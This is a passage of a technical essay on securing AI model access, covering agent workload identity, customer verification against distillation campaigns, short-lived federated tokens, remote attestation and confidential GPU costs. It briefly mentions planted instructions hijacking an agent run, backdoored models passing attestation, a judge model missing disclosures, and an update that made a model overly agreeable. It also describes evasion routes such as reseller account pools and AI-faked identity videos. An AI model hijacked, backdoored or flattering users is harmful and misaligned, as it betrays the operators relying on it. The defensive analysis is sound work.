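Administrators also have to decide what counts as one caller. The simplest option is to give the coding agent a single lasting identity. The access rules then rarely need changing, and administrators can find everything the agent has done by searching the logs for that identity. But if a planted instruction takes over one run, the employer cannot use the identity to block that run without stopping everyone else's.

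Giving each run its own identity solves this and lets an investigator trace a call to one session. It also fits *just-in-time* access, in which a program receives permissions when a task starts and loses them when it ends. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) recommend this kind of access for agents in *Who Governs the Machine?* and point out that a series of individually allowed steps can lead to a result that nobody approved. Grouping records by run makes such a series easier to spot.

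But giving each run its own identity creates a lot of identities. By Kurtz and Krawiecka's count, companies already have more than 80 machine identities for every human one. Nobody can write a rule for a run that doesn't exist yet, so with SPIRE another program would have to add and remove an entry for every run. Agents that start helper agents make this harder, because each helper may need an identity as well.

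A third option is to tie the identity to a version of the software. Feldman and colleagues describe entries that require the program to have a particular hash, so a modified copy gets no identity. Alice's employer could test and approve version 12 of the agent, and keep version 13 out until someone has tested it too. Every update then needs a new entry, and if someone forgets to add it, the agent stops working.

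The hash also doesn't cover the model, which runs on the provider's machines, or the agent's standing instructions if they come from a separate file. A change to either could alter the agent's behavior without changing its hash.

GitHub's token allows a compromise because it contains both the lasting name of the job's file and the ID of the run. Alice's employer can base its access rules on the file's name and record the run ID with every call. Requiring an exact version is probably worthwhile only for agents that can do serious damage, such as those that can merge code.

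### Checking the customer behind the account

Workload identity helps Alice's employer control its own programs, but the model provider learns little about the employer from it. A fraudulent company can run its own SPIRE server and sign valid tokens. The provider needs customer verification to find out who is behind an account.

In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity to use its models for defensive work that its safeguards might otherwise block.

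The best public evidence on how people get around such checks comes from *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but their terms forbid competitors to do it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. According to Lawfare, Google and OpenAI also reported distillation attacks that month, and one attack on Google's Gemini involved 100,000 queries.

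Anthropic's totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so limits on individual accounts would have caught little. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers distilling Claude went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

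Anthropic detected the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. The wording of prompts also helped, as in Anthropic's example of a request for expert data analysis, which looks harmless alone but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September. They described a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and said the companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. StepFun, for instance, spread its work over a pool of employees' accounts, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation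 of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Identity checks may do little to stop this method, because the person who signed up can be real.

The accusations come from AI companies with a commercial interest in the matter and from a government that competes with China. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to its questions. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they gave no direct evidence.

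### Fake identities

Anthropic responded in February by tightening verification on the routes fraudsters had used most: educational accounts, security research programmes and startups. But it was still reporting networks of fake accounts in September.

Stricter identity checks, such as those that require live video, can also fail. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026) reports that police in the Chinese province of Shandong broke up a group that bought people's names, identity numbers and photographs for less than two dollars a set. The group used AI to turn the photographs into videos of people blinking and moving their heads, then submitted the videos in place of live camera footage. It allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts this way.

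Those were accounts on Chinese social media and video apps, and a model provider's checks may be stricter. Still, at two dollars each, identities for all 24,000 accounts that Anthropic found would cost $48,000, which is very little for a company that trains large models. Identities from countries where Anthropic does business may cost more. Banks face a similar problem, according to *Navigating Increasingly Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threat and Fraud Tactics*, which cites a US Treasury alert about criminals who use AI to alter or generate pictures of passports and driving licences.

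Customer verification is probably most useful when combined with monitoring, because it makes each banned account harder to replace. This works reasonably well against distillation, which needs a huge number of requests. Someone who wants a model's help with a single break-in may need only one account and a short conversation, which leaves much less of a pattern to detect. The check at sign-up therefore matters more for models with strong hacking abilities, though a stolen key still bypasses it.

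### Privacy and access

Identity checks also affect honest customers. A provider that collects passports and face videos holds the kind of data that the Shandong group was buying. It can reduce the risk by having a specialist company examine the documents and report only whether the person passed, though the specialist then becomes a target. Customers may also be reluctant to ask about their health or legal troubles if the provider knows their legal name. Many already have limited anonymity because they pay by card, but a card number reveals less than a passport.

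Identity checks can also exclude people who have no document that the provider accepts, and students or independent security researchers who may have no employer to vouch for them. Anthropic's stricter rules apply to some of these groups. The usual response is to verify only customers who want the riskiest capabilities and leave ordinary models open to everyone. This seems right to me in principle, but it gets harder as ordinary models become more capable.

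Monitoring also flags some legitimate customers because their usage looks like distillation. A company with hundreds of coding agents sends the same standing instructions thousands of times a day, and so does a researcher running a benchmark. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 legitimate ones, so about 30% of the flagged accounts would be legitimate.

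The US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, this can mean shallower reasoning, and the provider should not tell the customer, because a real distiller would switch to another account. The agencies make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom providers should inform. The Next Web objects that every false alarm leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing.

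The objection is strong for customers such as Alice's employer. If the provider wrongly flags the employer's account, Alice's agent might write worse code for weeks while the gateway logs only successful calls. Blocking the account or demanding more proof of identity would reveal more to a distiller, but would also let an honest customer appeal.

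## Short-lived credentials for calling a model

A thief can steal a credential from a customer who has passed every identity check. The simplest credential is an *API key*, a fixed string that a program sends with every model call. It is a bearer token, so it works for anyone who copies it, and many keys never expire. OpenAI has let customers set expiry dates on project keys only since 10 September 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists key lifetimes of 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days or a custom period, along with an option for no expiry.

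Administrators at both companies can set a maximum lifetime, but OpenAI applies its limit only to new keys. Mistral AI does the same, and its limit is off by default, according to its *API key expiration policy*. An old key with no expiry date therefore keeps working until someone deletes it.

An API key also may not show which program made a call. If Alice's employer uses one key for the coding agent, a chatbot and a nightly report, the provider can't tell from the key which of them made a call. Anthropic's older keys belong to a workspace (a division of the customer's account) and aren't tied to any identity. Its newer keys are tied to either a person or a *service account*, a named identity for software. A service account identifies the program that made a call only if each program has its own account.

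### Leaked keys

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public code on GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. The total includes 113,000 DeepSeek keys and also covers supporting services, such as search tools for agents. GitGuardian reports that leaks of Claude keys rose by 220%. It added many AI-specific detectors during the year, so some of the increase may come from better detection.

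Owners are slow to revoke leaked credentials. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials of all kinds that had leaked in 2022 and worked at the time. More than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier.

Coding agents can also leak keys by committing them in code. Commits that developers made with Claude Code contained 31 secrets per 1,000 in August 2025, about 2.4 times the rate for people working alone. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people working alone.

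### Exchanging an identity for an access token

Alice's employer can avoid storing a key at all by exchanging the agent's identity token for a short-lived access token. OpenAI introduced this arrangement, called *workload identity federation*, in May 2026, and Anthropic made its version generally available in June. An administrator has to set up three things beforehand:

- **An issuer**, the service whose identity tokens the model provider should trust, such as GitHub Actions or the company's SPIRE server.
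- **A matching rule**, which lists the claims a token must contain. Anthropic calls this a federation rule, and OpenAI's API calls it a service account mapping.
- **A service account**, which the program acts as once its token has matched the rule.

Suppose Alice's agent runs as a GitHub Actions job and calls Claude. Based on Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the exchange goes like this:

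1. The job gets an identity token from GitHub.
2. Anthropic's code library, running inside the agent, sends the token to Anthropic with the IDs of the organisation, the rule and the service account.
3. Anthropic verifies the token's signature and expiry time.
4. Anthropic compares the claims with the rule. If they don't match, it refuses without giving a reason, so that outsiders can't work out the rule by trial and error. Administrators can usually look up the reason.
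5. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token and its lifetime in seconds.
6. The agent sends the access token with each model call, and the library repeats the exchange before the token expires.

OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* specifies that the exchange's response contains no refresh token, which is a credential for getting new access tokens. A thief who steals only the access token therefore can't renew it.

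The rule also limits what the access token can do. By default, Anthropic gives it the same access as a workspace API key, which includes uploaded files and hosted agents. Anthropic's *WIF reference* lists a narrower scope called `workspace:inference`, which covers little beyond model calls. That is enough for Alice's agent. Someone who stole a token with this scope could run up a bill but could not read the company's uploaded files. Administrators can also narrow the permissions in an OpenAI mapping.

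Federation also improves the records. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), the audit log links every exchange and request to a service account.

### How long an access token lasts

At both companies, the lifetime depends on how much time the identity token has left. Let R be the lifetime set in the rule and I the seconds remaining on the identity token. The access token's lifetime is then:

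Anthropic: the lesser of R and 2 × I, but never less than 60 seconds

OpenAI API: at most the lesser of 3,600 seconds and I

At Anthropic, R can range from 60 to 86,400 seconds (24 hours) and defaults to 3,600. The table shows the results with the default.

| Time left on identity token | Anthropic access token | OpenAI access token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 60 s | At most 20 s |
| 300 s | 600 s | At most 300 s |
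| 600 s | 1,200 s | At most 600 s |
| 3,600 s | 3,600 s | At most 3,600 s |

In the third row, Anthropic's token lasts 1,200 seconds, because twice 600 is less than the rule's 3,600. It keeps working for ten minutes after the identity token expires. Anthropic calls this extra time a "small margin", but by default it accepts identity tokens that last up to an hour. With a high enough R, an access token can therefore last two hours, including one hour after the identity token expires. OpenAI's token never expires later than the identity token.

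A new GitHub identity token lasts about five minutes, as does a SPIRE token with default settings, so the second row is the best case for many programs. Even if the administrator sets R to 24 hours, the credential a GitHub job gets from Anthropic lasts at most ten minutes.

OpenAI has separate rules for Codex, its coding agent. An administrator can set an access token's lifetime anywhere from 60 to 3,600 seconds, but again the token can't outlive the identity token. According to OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*, tightening a rule affects only new exchanges, and tokens already issued can work until they expire. Disabling the rule revokes those tokens, so in an emergency an administrator should do that before correcting the rule.

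If an identity token contains a unique ID, Anthropic by default accepts it only once, so a long job has to fetch a new one for each renewal. Anthropic's library rereads the token from a file each time, and a job that fetched only one GitHub token at the start will fail when its access token expires. The restriction is useful because a thief who copies an identity token after the agent has exchanged it can't exchange it again. If the thief exchanges it first, the agent's own attempt fails and the history records that the token was reused, although faulty retry code is the usual cause of such records.

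### Choosing a lifetime

Shorter lifetimes give a thief less time but require more exchanges. Anthropic's library tries to replace a token 120 seconds before it expires. The token in use therefore has between L and 120 seconds left, where L is its full lifetime. If a thief copies it at a random moment, the average time left is:

(L + 120) / 2

For a one-hour token, this is (3,600 + 120) / 2 = 1,860 seconds, or 31 minutes. For a five-minute token, it is 210 seconds. A busy agent replaces its token every L − 120 seconds, so it makes 86,400 / (L − 120) exchanges per day, or about 25 with one-hour tokens and 480 with five-minute tokens.

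Exchanging tokens more often also makes the agent more vulnerable to outages. If the exchange fails at the 120-second mark, the library keeps using the old token for another 90 seconds and then reports an error. The last column of the table gives the chance that the agent stops if the identity provider or the exchange service goes down for five minutes, starting at a random time.

| Lifetime | Average time left when stolen | Exchanges per day | Chance a stolen token still works after 10 minutes | Chance a 5-minute outage stops the agent |
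|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 210 s | 480 | 0% | 100% |
| 600 s | 360 s | 180 | 0% | 44% |
| 3,600 s | 1,860 s | 25 | 86% | 6% |
| 7,200 s | 3,660 s | 12 | 93% | 3% |

OpenAI suggests a ten-minute token lifetime as a starting point for Codex, and Anthropic's setup wizard fills in the same figure. This seems sensible for a coding agent, which can usually wait out a short outage. A service that answers customers all day may need longer-lived tokens. Lifetimes of two minutes or less don't suit Anthropic's replacement schedule, because a token would be due for replacement as soon as it arrived.

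Any of these is much safer than an API key against the kind of leak that GitGuardian counts. If Alice's agent accidentally commits a ten-minute token to a public repository, the token will have expired long before someone retests it four years later.

### Rules that admit the wrong program

GitHub signs identity tokens for all the repositories it hosts, and every token has the same issuer. Suppose an administrator wants the agent to run only from the main branch, and writes a rule that requires the branch claim to be `refs/heads/main` and the audience to be Anthropic. Anthropic's validation would allow this rule, since it rejects only rules that have no condition besides the audience. But the rule doesn't specify a repository, so anyone with a GitHub account could run a job on the main branch of their own repository, request a token for that audience, and get access to the employer's service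 account.

The outsider would also need the IDs that go with the request, but those are not meant to be secret. Anthropic describes the configuration file that contains them as safe to commit.

A rule that accepts any subject beginning with the right repository's name keeps out strangers' repositories but still admits jobs that run on pull requests, where the code may not have been reviewed. Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* recommends also requiring either a protected branch or a deployment environment that needs a reviewer's approval.

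### Stolen signing keys and leftover API keys

A correct rule doesn't help if an attacker takes over the identity provider. The attacker can use the provider's signing key to forge a token for any program and get a new access token whenever the old one expires, so short lifetimes make no difference. The employer can remove the stolen key from the list of public keys it publishes, but OpenAI keeps a copy of that list for up to ten minutes and may continue to accept the key until then. Disabling the issuer at OpenAI blocks new exchanges directly.

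An attacker may not need the signing key. Anthropic warns that a long-lived cloud credential that can request identity tokens undermines the scheme. If Alice's employer keeps one in a configuration file, it still has a long-lived secret that an attacker could steal and use to gain access to the model.

Developers have a version of this problem on their laptops. Alice can run `ant auth login` with Anthropic's command-line tool to sign in through her browser instead of creating a key. The tool saves the resulting credentials, including a refresh token, in a file on her computer. Only her user account can read the file, but packages that her agent installs normally run under that account, so they can read it too.

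Old keys can also prevent a migration from taking effect. Anthropic's library looks for credentials in a fixed order and uses the first it finds, and it checks the `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` environment variable before the federation settings. If the employer sets up federation but forgets to remove the variable, the agent keeps using the old key and nothing appears to be wrong. The command `ant auth status` shows which credential is in use. Because Anthropic lets administrators re-enable a disabled key, the employer can disable the old key, see whether anything breaks, and then delete it.

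Codex uses the opposite order of precedence. According to OpenAI, if either of the two federation variables is present, Codex uses federation instead of API keys and saved logins. A half-finished setup then causes an error that someone will notice, which fits denial by default better than Anthropic's order does.

### Attackers who act in seconds

Expiry protects much less against software that steals a token and uses it immediately. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, searched for secrets as soon as a developer or build job installed the packages. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 compromised machines and found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Most of the machines (59%) were build machines rather than personal computers.

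A similar package could reach Alice's agent when it fetches the library for her test. Every access token in the table above has at least two minutes left when stolen. In the May 2026 break-in that CrowdStrike described, two minutes was long enough for nearly 200,000 model requests.

Expiry still limits the bill from a stolen token. At the $100,000 a day that Sysdig estimated for LLMjacking, a thief would cost the employer about $240 in 210 seconds and $2,150 in 1,860 seconds. But malware that stays on the machine can steal the next token too. Rate limits and spending caps help in that case, and OpenAI has offered hard monthly caps since July 2026.

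Some actions also have effects that outlast the token. Anthropic's administrative scope, `org:admin`, lets a token create new federation rules. If the organization already trusts GitHub as an issuer, a thief with such a token could use one request to add a rule that admits the thief's own repository, and would then keep access to the models after the token expires. Programs that only call models should never have this scope. OpenAI avoids the problem by not accepting federated tokens for administrative requests.

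### Tying a token to a key

Anthropic and OpenAI both issue access tokens as bearer tokens, so a thief can *replay* a stolen one by sending it again from another machine. A *key-bound* token prevents this because it contains a fingerprint of a public key, and each request must include proof that the sender has the matching private key. The private key never leaves the sender's machine, so a thief can't get it by copying a request.

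Two standards bind a token to its client in different ways. One uses mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption behind `https` addresses, and normally only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS the client presents one too, and the server checks that the certificate's fingerprint matches the one in the token. Transmit Security's *Authenticate using mutual TLS* describes this binding as a protection against token theft that meets a security standard for financial services.

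In the other standard, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client signs a short statement for every request and doesn't need a client certificate. The statement includes the web address, the type of request and the time, so a thief who copies a request from a log can reuse the statement only briefly, and only for the same address and type of request. A server that records the statements it has received can also reject a second copy.

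OpenAI made mutual TLS generally available in August 2026, but its version doesn't bind tokens to certificates. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains that the certificate is an additional check. Suppose Alice's coding agent and the company's chatbot have separate certificates, and OpenAI accepts both for the same project. A thief can't use the agent's token alone, but one who has also taken over the chatbot's machine can send the token with the chatbot's certificate and pass both checks. OpenAI doesn't consult revocation lists, so after a theft the employer has to replace or deactivate the trusted certificate. At xAI, all the API keys in a team share one mutual TLS configuration.

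Programs that call the Claude Platform on Amazon's cloud (AWS) can also avoid bearer tokens by using SigV4, Amazon's method of signing each request with a secret that the program never sends. AWS offers an ordinary API key as a simpler option for local development and scripts.

An *IP allowlist*, which accepts requests only from listed network addresses, is easier to set up and blocks a stolen token used from any other address. It doesn't stop a malicious package running on the agent's own machine, because the package's requests come from an approved address.

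Key-bound tokens have much the same weakness. If the private key is in a file that the package can read, the package can copy it along with the token. A security chip can prevent the package from copying the key, but the package may still be able to use the chip to sign requests for as long as the job runs. Keeping both the token and the private key in the gateway prevents the package from accessing them, though it could still send model calls through the gateway.

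## Proving which model and software answer a call

A model provider can identify its callers from the credentials described in the last section, but Alice's employer has much weaker evidence of which model and software answer its calls. The provider or a reseller fills in the model name in each response, and even an honest provider changes what runs under that name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with its users. OpenAI rolled the update back within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout.

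OpenAI's responses can also include a `system_fingerprint` field, which the company says identifies the server's configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether the fingerprint stays the same for a given model name. They sent one fixed prompt with fixed settings from a single account for two months and collected 11,600 responses for each of six names. The name `gpt-4.1` returned 223 fingerprints, and even the most consistent name, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, returned 37, the most common of which appeared in only 18.8% of its responses.

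A fingerprint may also change with the hardware or the serving software, and OpenAI doesn't document exactly what it covers, so these numbers don't show that OpenAI swapped the models. A customer also can't use the field to confirm that today's model is the one it tested last month. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated.

Another approach is to ask the model test questions. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, a tool that uses eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. This can catch a crude substitution, but a dishonest host that recognises the questions can tune its answers to them.

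Remote attestation gives stronger evidence than the model's behaviour because it relies on hardware signatures. Xie and colleagues used it to check the software in a gateway, and it can also cover the model server. However, the provider has to set it up, because a customer can't do so from outside.

### From start-up to a signed report

Systems for attested model calls usually run the serving software in a *confidential virtual machine*, a TEE that holds a whole operating system and whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, and Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe similar procedures for checking one. If Alice's employer does the check from its own gateway, it goes roughly like this:

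1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the first piece of software before running it. Each piece then hashes the next one before starting it.
2. The gateway sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The server creates a new pair of encryption keys. It passes the nonce and a hash of the public key to the processor.
4. The processor's security hardware signs a report that contains the software hashes, the nonce and the hash of the public key.
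5. The gateway checks the signature. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the chipmaker, and the gateway confirms that nobody has revoked any of them.
6. The gateway checks the nonce and compares the software hashes with a list of approved values.
7. If everything matches, the gateway uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends Alice's source code.

The hashes in step 1 form a hash chain like the one for logs. They go into a register that software can add to but not overwrite, so a program can't erase the record of what started before it.

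The nonce prevents the host from saving a good report, changing the software, and then sending the old report. The report includes the public key because an attacker could otherwise forward the gateway's nonce to an honest server, pass back that server's report, and then read the source code. Bodea and colleagues checked their version of the exchange with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. They proved that a customer who accepts the report shares a secret key with a genuine server and that an attacker on the network can't learn that key. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are reliable.

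A model's owner can use the same procedure to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The owner stores the encrypted weights on the rented server, and a separate key service releases the decryption key only after checking the server's report.

Checking only the start-up hashes is not enough. Many confidential virtual machines run under Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running machine while the hashes would still match. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore also measures the AI application and releases keys only to that application. It turns off the operating system's memory-dump features so that the administrator can't copy the keys out of memory.

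Checking the processor and the GPU took 1.16 seconds on average in Schambach and colleagues' tests. A real deployment would probably be slower, because the test verifier ran on the same computer as the server and the researchers had to skip Intel's signature check, as their pre-production processor used a different root key. But the gateway needs to check the hardware only once per connection, not for every model call.

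### Adding the GPU and the weights

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory, so a report on the CPU alone is not enough. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the H100. The confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report on its firmware and settings. The GPU creates the signing key when it starts, and that key is itself signed with a permanent key inside the chip. Nvidia says that its newer Blackwell GPUs have a private key fused into the silicon at the factory, and that no software can read it.

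The verifier then downloads a list of expected measurements from Nvidia and compares them with the report. It therefore has to trust Nvidia both to make the chip and to say what should be running on it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the design as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

The processor and the GPU agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them. In Bodea and colleagues' design, the processor's signed report includes a hash of the GPU's report, which ties the two reports together.

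The start-up hashes cover the serving software but not the weights, which the server loads later. The serving software therefore has to hash the weights and add the result to the signed evidence. The processor then attests to the serving software, which attests to the weights. If the serving software doesn't hash the weights, the operator can switch to a cheaper model without changing the report.

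*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) is designed to let regulators check an AI agent without seeing a company's secret weights. It runs the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and provides a hash of the weights of every model involved. The regulator compares each hash with the one for the model the company says it used. KNOX also logs every tool call and whether it was allowed or blocked. A single hardware signature, which takes about four milliseconds, covers the log of the whole run. KNOX's additions account for less than 1% of the running time, excluding the TEE's own overhead.

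A weight hash could also solve the problem that Ristea and Mavroudis found with model names. An auditor who tests a model before its release can publish the hash, and customers can later check that their calls run on the same weights. But any change to the weights produces a completely different hash, so customers can't use it to distinguish a slightly compressed copy that behaves almost identically from a sabotaged one. A provider that updates its model every week would need a new audit every week, or customers would have to accept hashes of models that nobody outside the company had tested.

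### Where the approved hashes come from

Alice's employer can approve software it built itself, but most users of a hosted service have to learn the right hashes from someone else. If they ask the operator, a dishonest operator can give them the hash of a malicious program.

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, in TEEs designed so that Meta can't see inside them. In the design that Meta's engineers published in April 2025, a phone connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta. The phone then checks the server's report while setting up the encrypted connection, which is called *attested TLS*. It compares the software hashes in the report with a ledger that a third party maintains. To send one user's messages to a special version of the software, Meta would therefore have to add that version's hash to the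 ledger, where others could notice it.

Researchers still can't tell what a program does from its hash in a ledger, so they need a copy of the program or its source code to examine. With source code, they also need a *reproducible build*, in which the same code always produces an identical program, so that they can build the program themselves and compare its hash with the one in the ledger.

An attacker could divert an attested TLS connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and covered in SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The client verifies the legitimate server but encrypts its data for the compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The attack works because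 the report identifies the software but not the server's location. The flaw is rated high severity and affects Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. An internet standards group is now using formal verification as it works on the protocol.

### Giving an agent an attested identity

Workload identity can be tied to a version of an agent's program, but this leaves out the model and any standing instructions kept in a separate file. Omega, a system Bodea and colleagues published in December 2025, includes both. For Alice's coding agent, the attested identity would cover the agent's code and prompts, the model, any *adapter* (a small set of extra weights that customises a model), and the tools and other agents that influence its behaviour. Changing one word of the standing prompt would change the identity.

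When the agent finishes a task, Omega also hashes the input, the user's policy and the result. It signs these hashes together with those of the other components, which gives the user evidence of the request, the agent and model that handled it, and the result.

Measuring everything from scratch for each task would be slow. Booting a confidential virtual machine took about 18.1 seconds in Bodea and colleagues' tests, and attesting each part took additional time:

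| Part | When it changes | Time to attest |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | When the operator restarts or updates it | 8.3 s |
| Model | When the customer or provider chooses another version | 15.6 s |
| Agent | When its developer changes it | 1.6 s |
| Input and output | With every task | About 0.2 s |

With a separate virtual machine for every agent and no reuse, the total would be 43.8 seconds (18.1 + 8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 0.2). This is hard to justify for an agent that only reads one file, and a coding agent may start several such helpers. AMD's hardware also supports only about 500 confidential virtual machines per server.

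Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and reuses the measurements of anything that hasn't changed. A new agent starts in about 0.1 seconds, and a second task for a known agent adds only the 0.2 seconds for its input and output. Sharing a virtual machine makes the separation between agents weaker. The design relies on privilege levels in AMD's processors to keep an agent away from the platform's own code. The prototype doesn't have this protection yet, and the tests also ran without the measured start-up described above. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

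Even without them, each step of a task took 36% longer on average than with ordinary containers and an unprotected GPU, but only 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines.

### What a valid report leaves open

If the hardware is sound, a valid report proves that a genuine chip loaded particular software and, when the chain extends that far, particular weights and prompts. It does not prove that the model is safe. If a model has a hidden backdoor and Alice's employer has approved its hash, the check will pass every time.

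The report also doesn't reveal faults in the software. If the approved version of the serving software writes every prompt to an unencrypted disk, anyone who read the code would see that, but the report contains only the code's hash. A bug might also let an intruder take over the software an hour after it loads. The server could still produce a perfect report, because the hashes describe the software as it was when it loaded.

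An attested identity, like a workload identity, stays the same when the agent reads a planted instruction, though Omega's record of the input may help an investigator afterwards.

Signed evidence can prove which model ran even when the model's decision was wrong. KNOX uses a language model to judge whether an agent's disclosures comply with privacy law, and it produces signed evidence of which judge ran. In tests with three agent models, the judge blocked every non-compliant disclosure from two of them but only 81.8% from the third. A regulator would receive valid proof that the intended judge had allowed the remaining disclosures.

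Duddu and colleagues also describe a gap in the evidence. KNOX creates a list of permitted operating-system functions for each task, and the signed record includes the list. But the hardware measures only the system's initial state, so its report alone can't confirm that the system applied the limits. They suggest closing this gap by measuring the installed limits too.

### What confidential mode costs

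GPUs calculate at the same speed in confidential mode, but encrypting the data that passes between the CPU and GPUs, and between GPUs, slows workloads down. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this slowdown on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each workload twice and changed only the confidential settings.

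| Study | GPUs | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s | Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, well configured | About 1.5% with four GPUs, 3% with eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Serving with the SGLang software as shipped | About 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Serving models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15.0% and 17.5% of throughput |
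| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Serving an 8-billion-parameter model, short requests | 35–63% |

The B200 results vary so widely because confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each command the processor sends to give the GPU work. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one step of text generation, with about 181 commands. The step took 2,644 microseconds in ordinary mode and 6,358 in confidential mode, or 2.4 times as long. The extra time per command accounts for more than half of the increase. They then recorded all the commands in advance and submitted them as a single batch, called a CUDA graph. This reduced the step to 2,500 microseconds in ordinary mode and 2,589 in confidential mode, a difference of 4%.

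CUDA graphs and some patches cut SGLang's overhead on one GPU from 35–39% to below 1%. This overhead is harder to avoid in training, because the GPUs constantly exchange results and have to encrypt all of them.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have a commercial reason to show that it slows models down very little. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, reports performance of up to 98% of normal. The paper reports bad results as well as good ones, and its paired runs are a careful method. An early, uncontrolled test showed a 16% performance loss, but the loss was only 2% after a clean restart.

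However, the low figures may not apply to Alice's agent. Asad and Grunseid found that overhead could also be high when the model reads a long input and writes a short output. A coding agent does this when it resends a long conversation to get one short tool call, unless the server has cached its earlier processing of the conversation.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) reports much larger slowdowns than the tuned B200 results. The three researchers, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, rented a single-GPU machine from Google's cloud. In confidential mode, throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for the smaller model and from 994 to 820 for the larger one. They report these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the confidential speed. The table instead gives 15.0% and 17.5%, dividing by the ordinary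 speed, as is usual for a loss. Users also waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first token.

Wang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, and the two studies used different GPUs, models and software, so newer hardware and better settings could each explain part of the difference. Their advice to reserve 15–25% extra capacity seems safer for a company that hasn't tuned its own system. Even that may be too little for a single-GPU server with small batches. Schambach and colleagues measured the 63% loss when the GPU handled one request at a time, and the 35% loss when it handled 64 at once. Duddu and colleagues state, based on earlier benchmarks, that TEEs reduce performance by less than 7%, but that figure is clearly too low as a general rule.

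### Stealing the signing key

All the evidence so far depends on a chip's signing keys staying secret. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted one from a fully updated Intel server. They built an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the computer and copies the traffic. The setup took tweezers, a soldering iron and less than $1,000 of mostly second-hand equipment, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Similar attacks had already broken servers with older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, but TEE.fail also works with DDR5, which the latest TEEs use.

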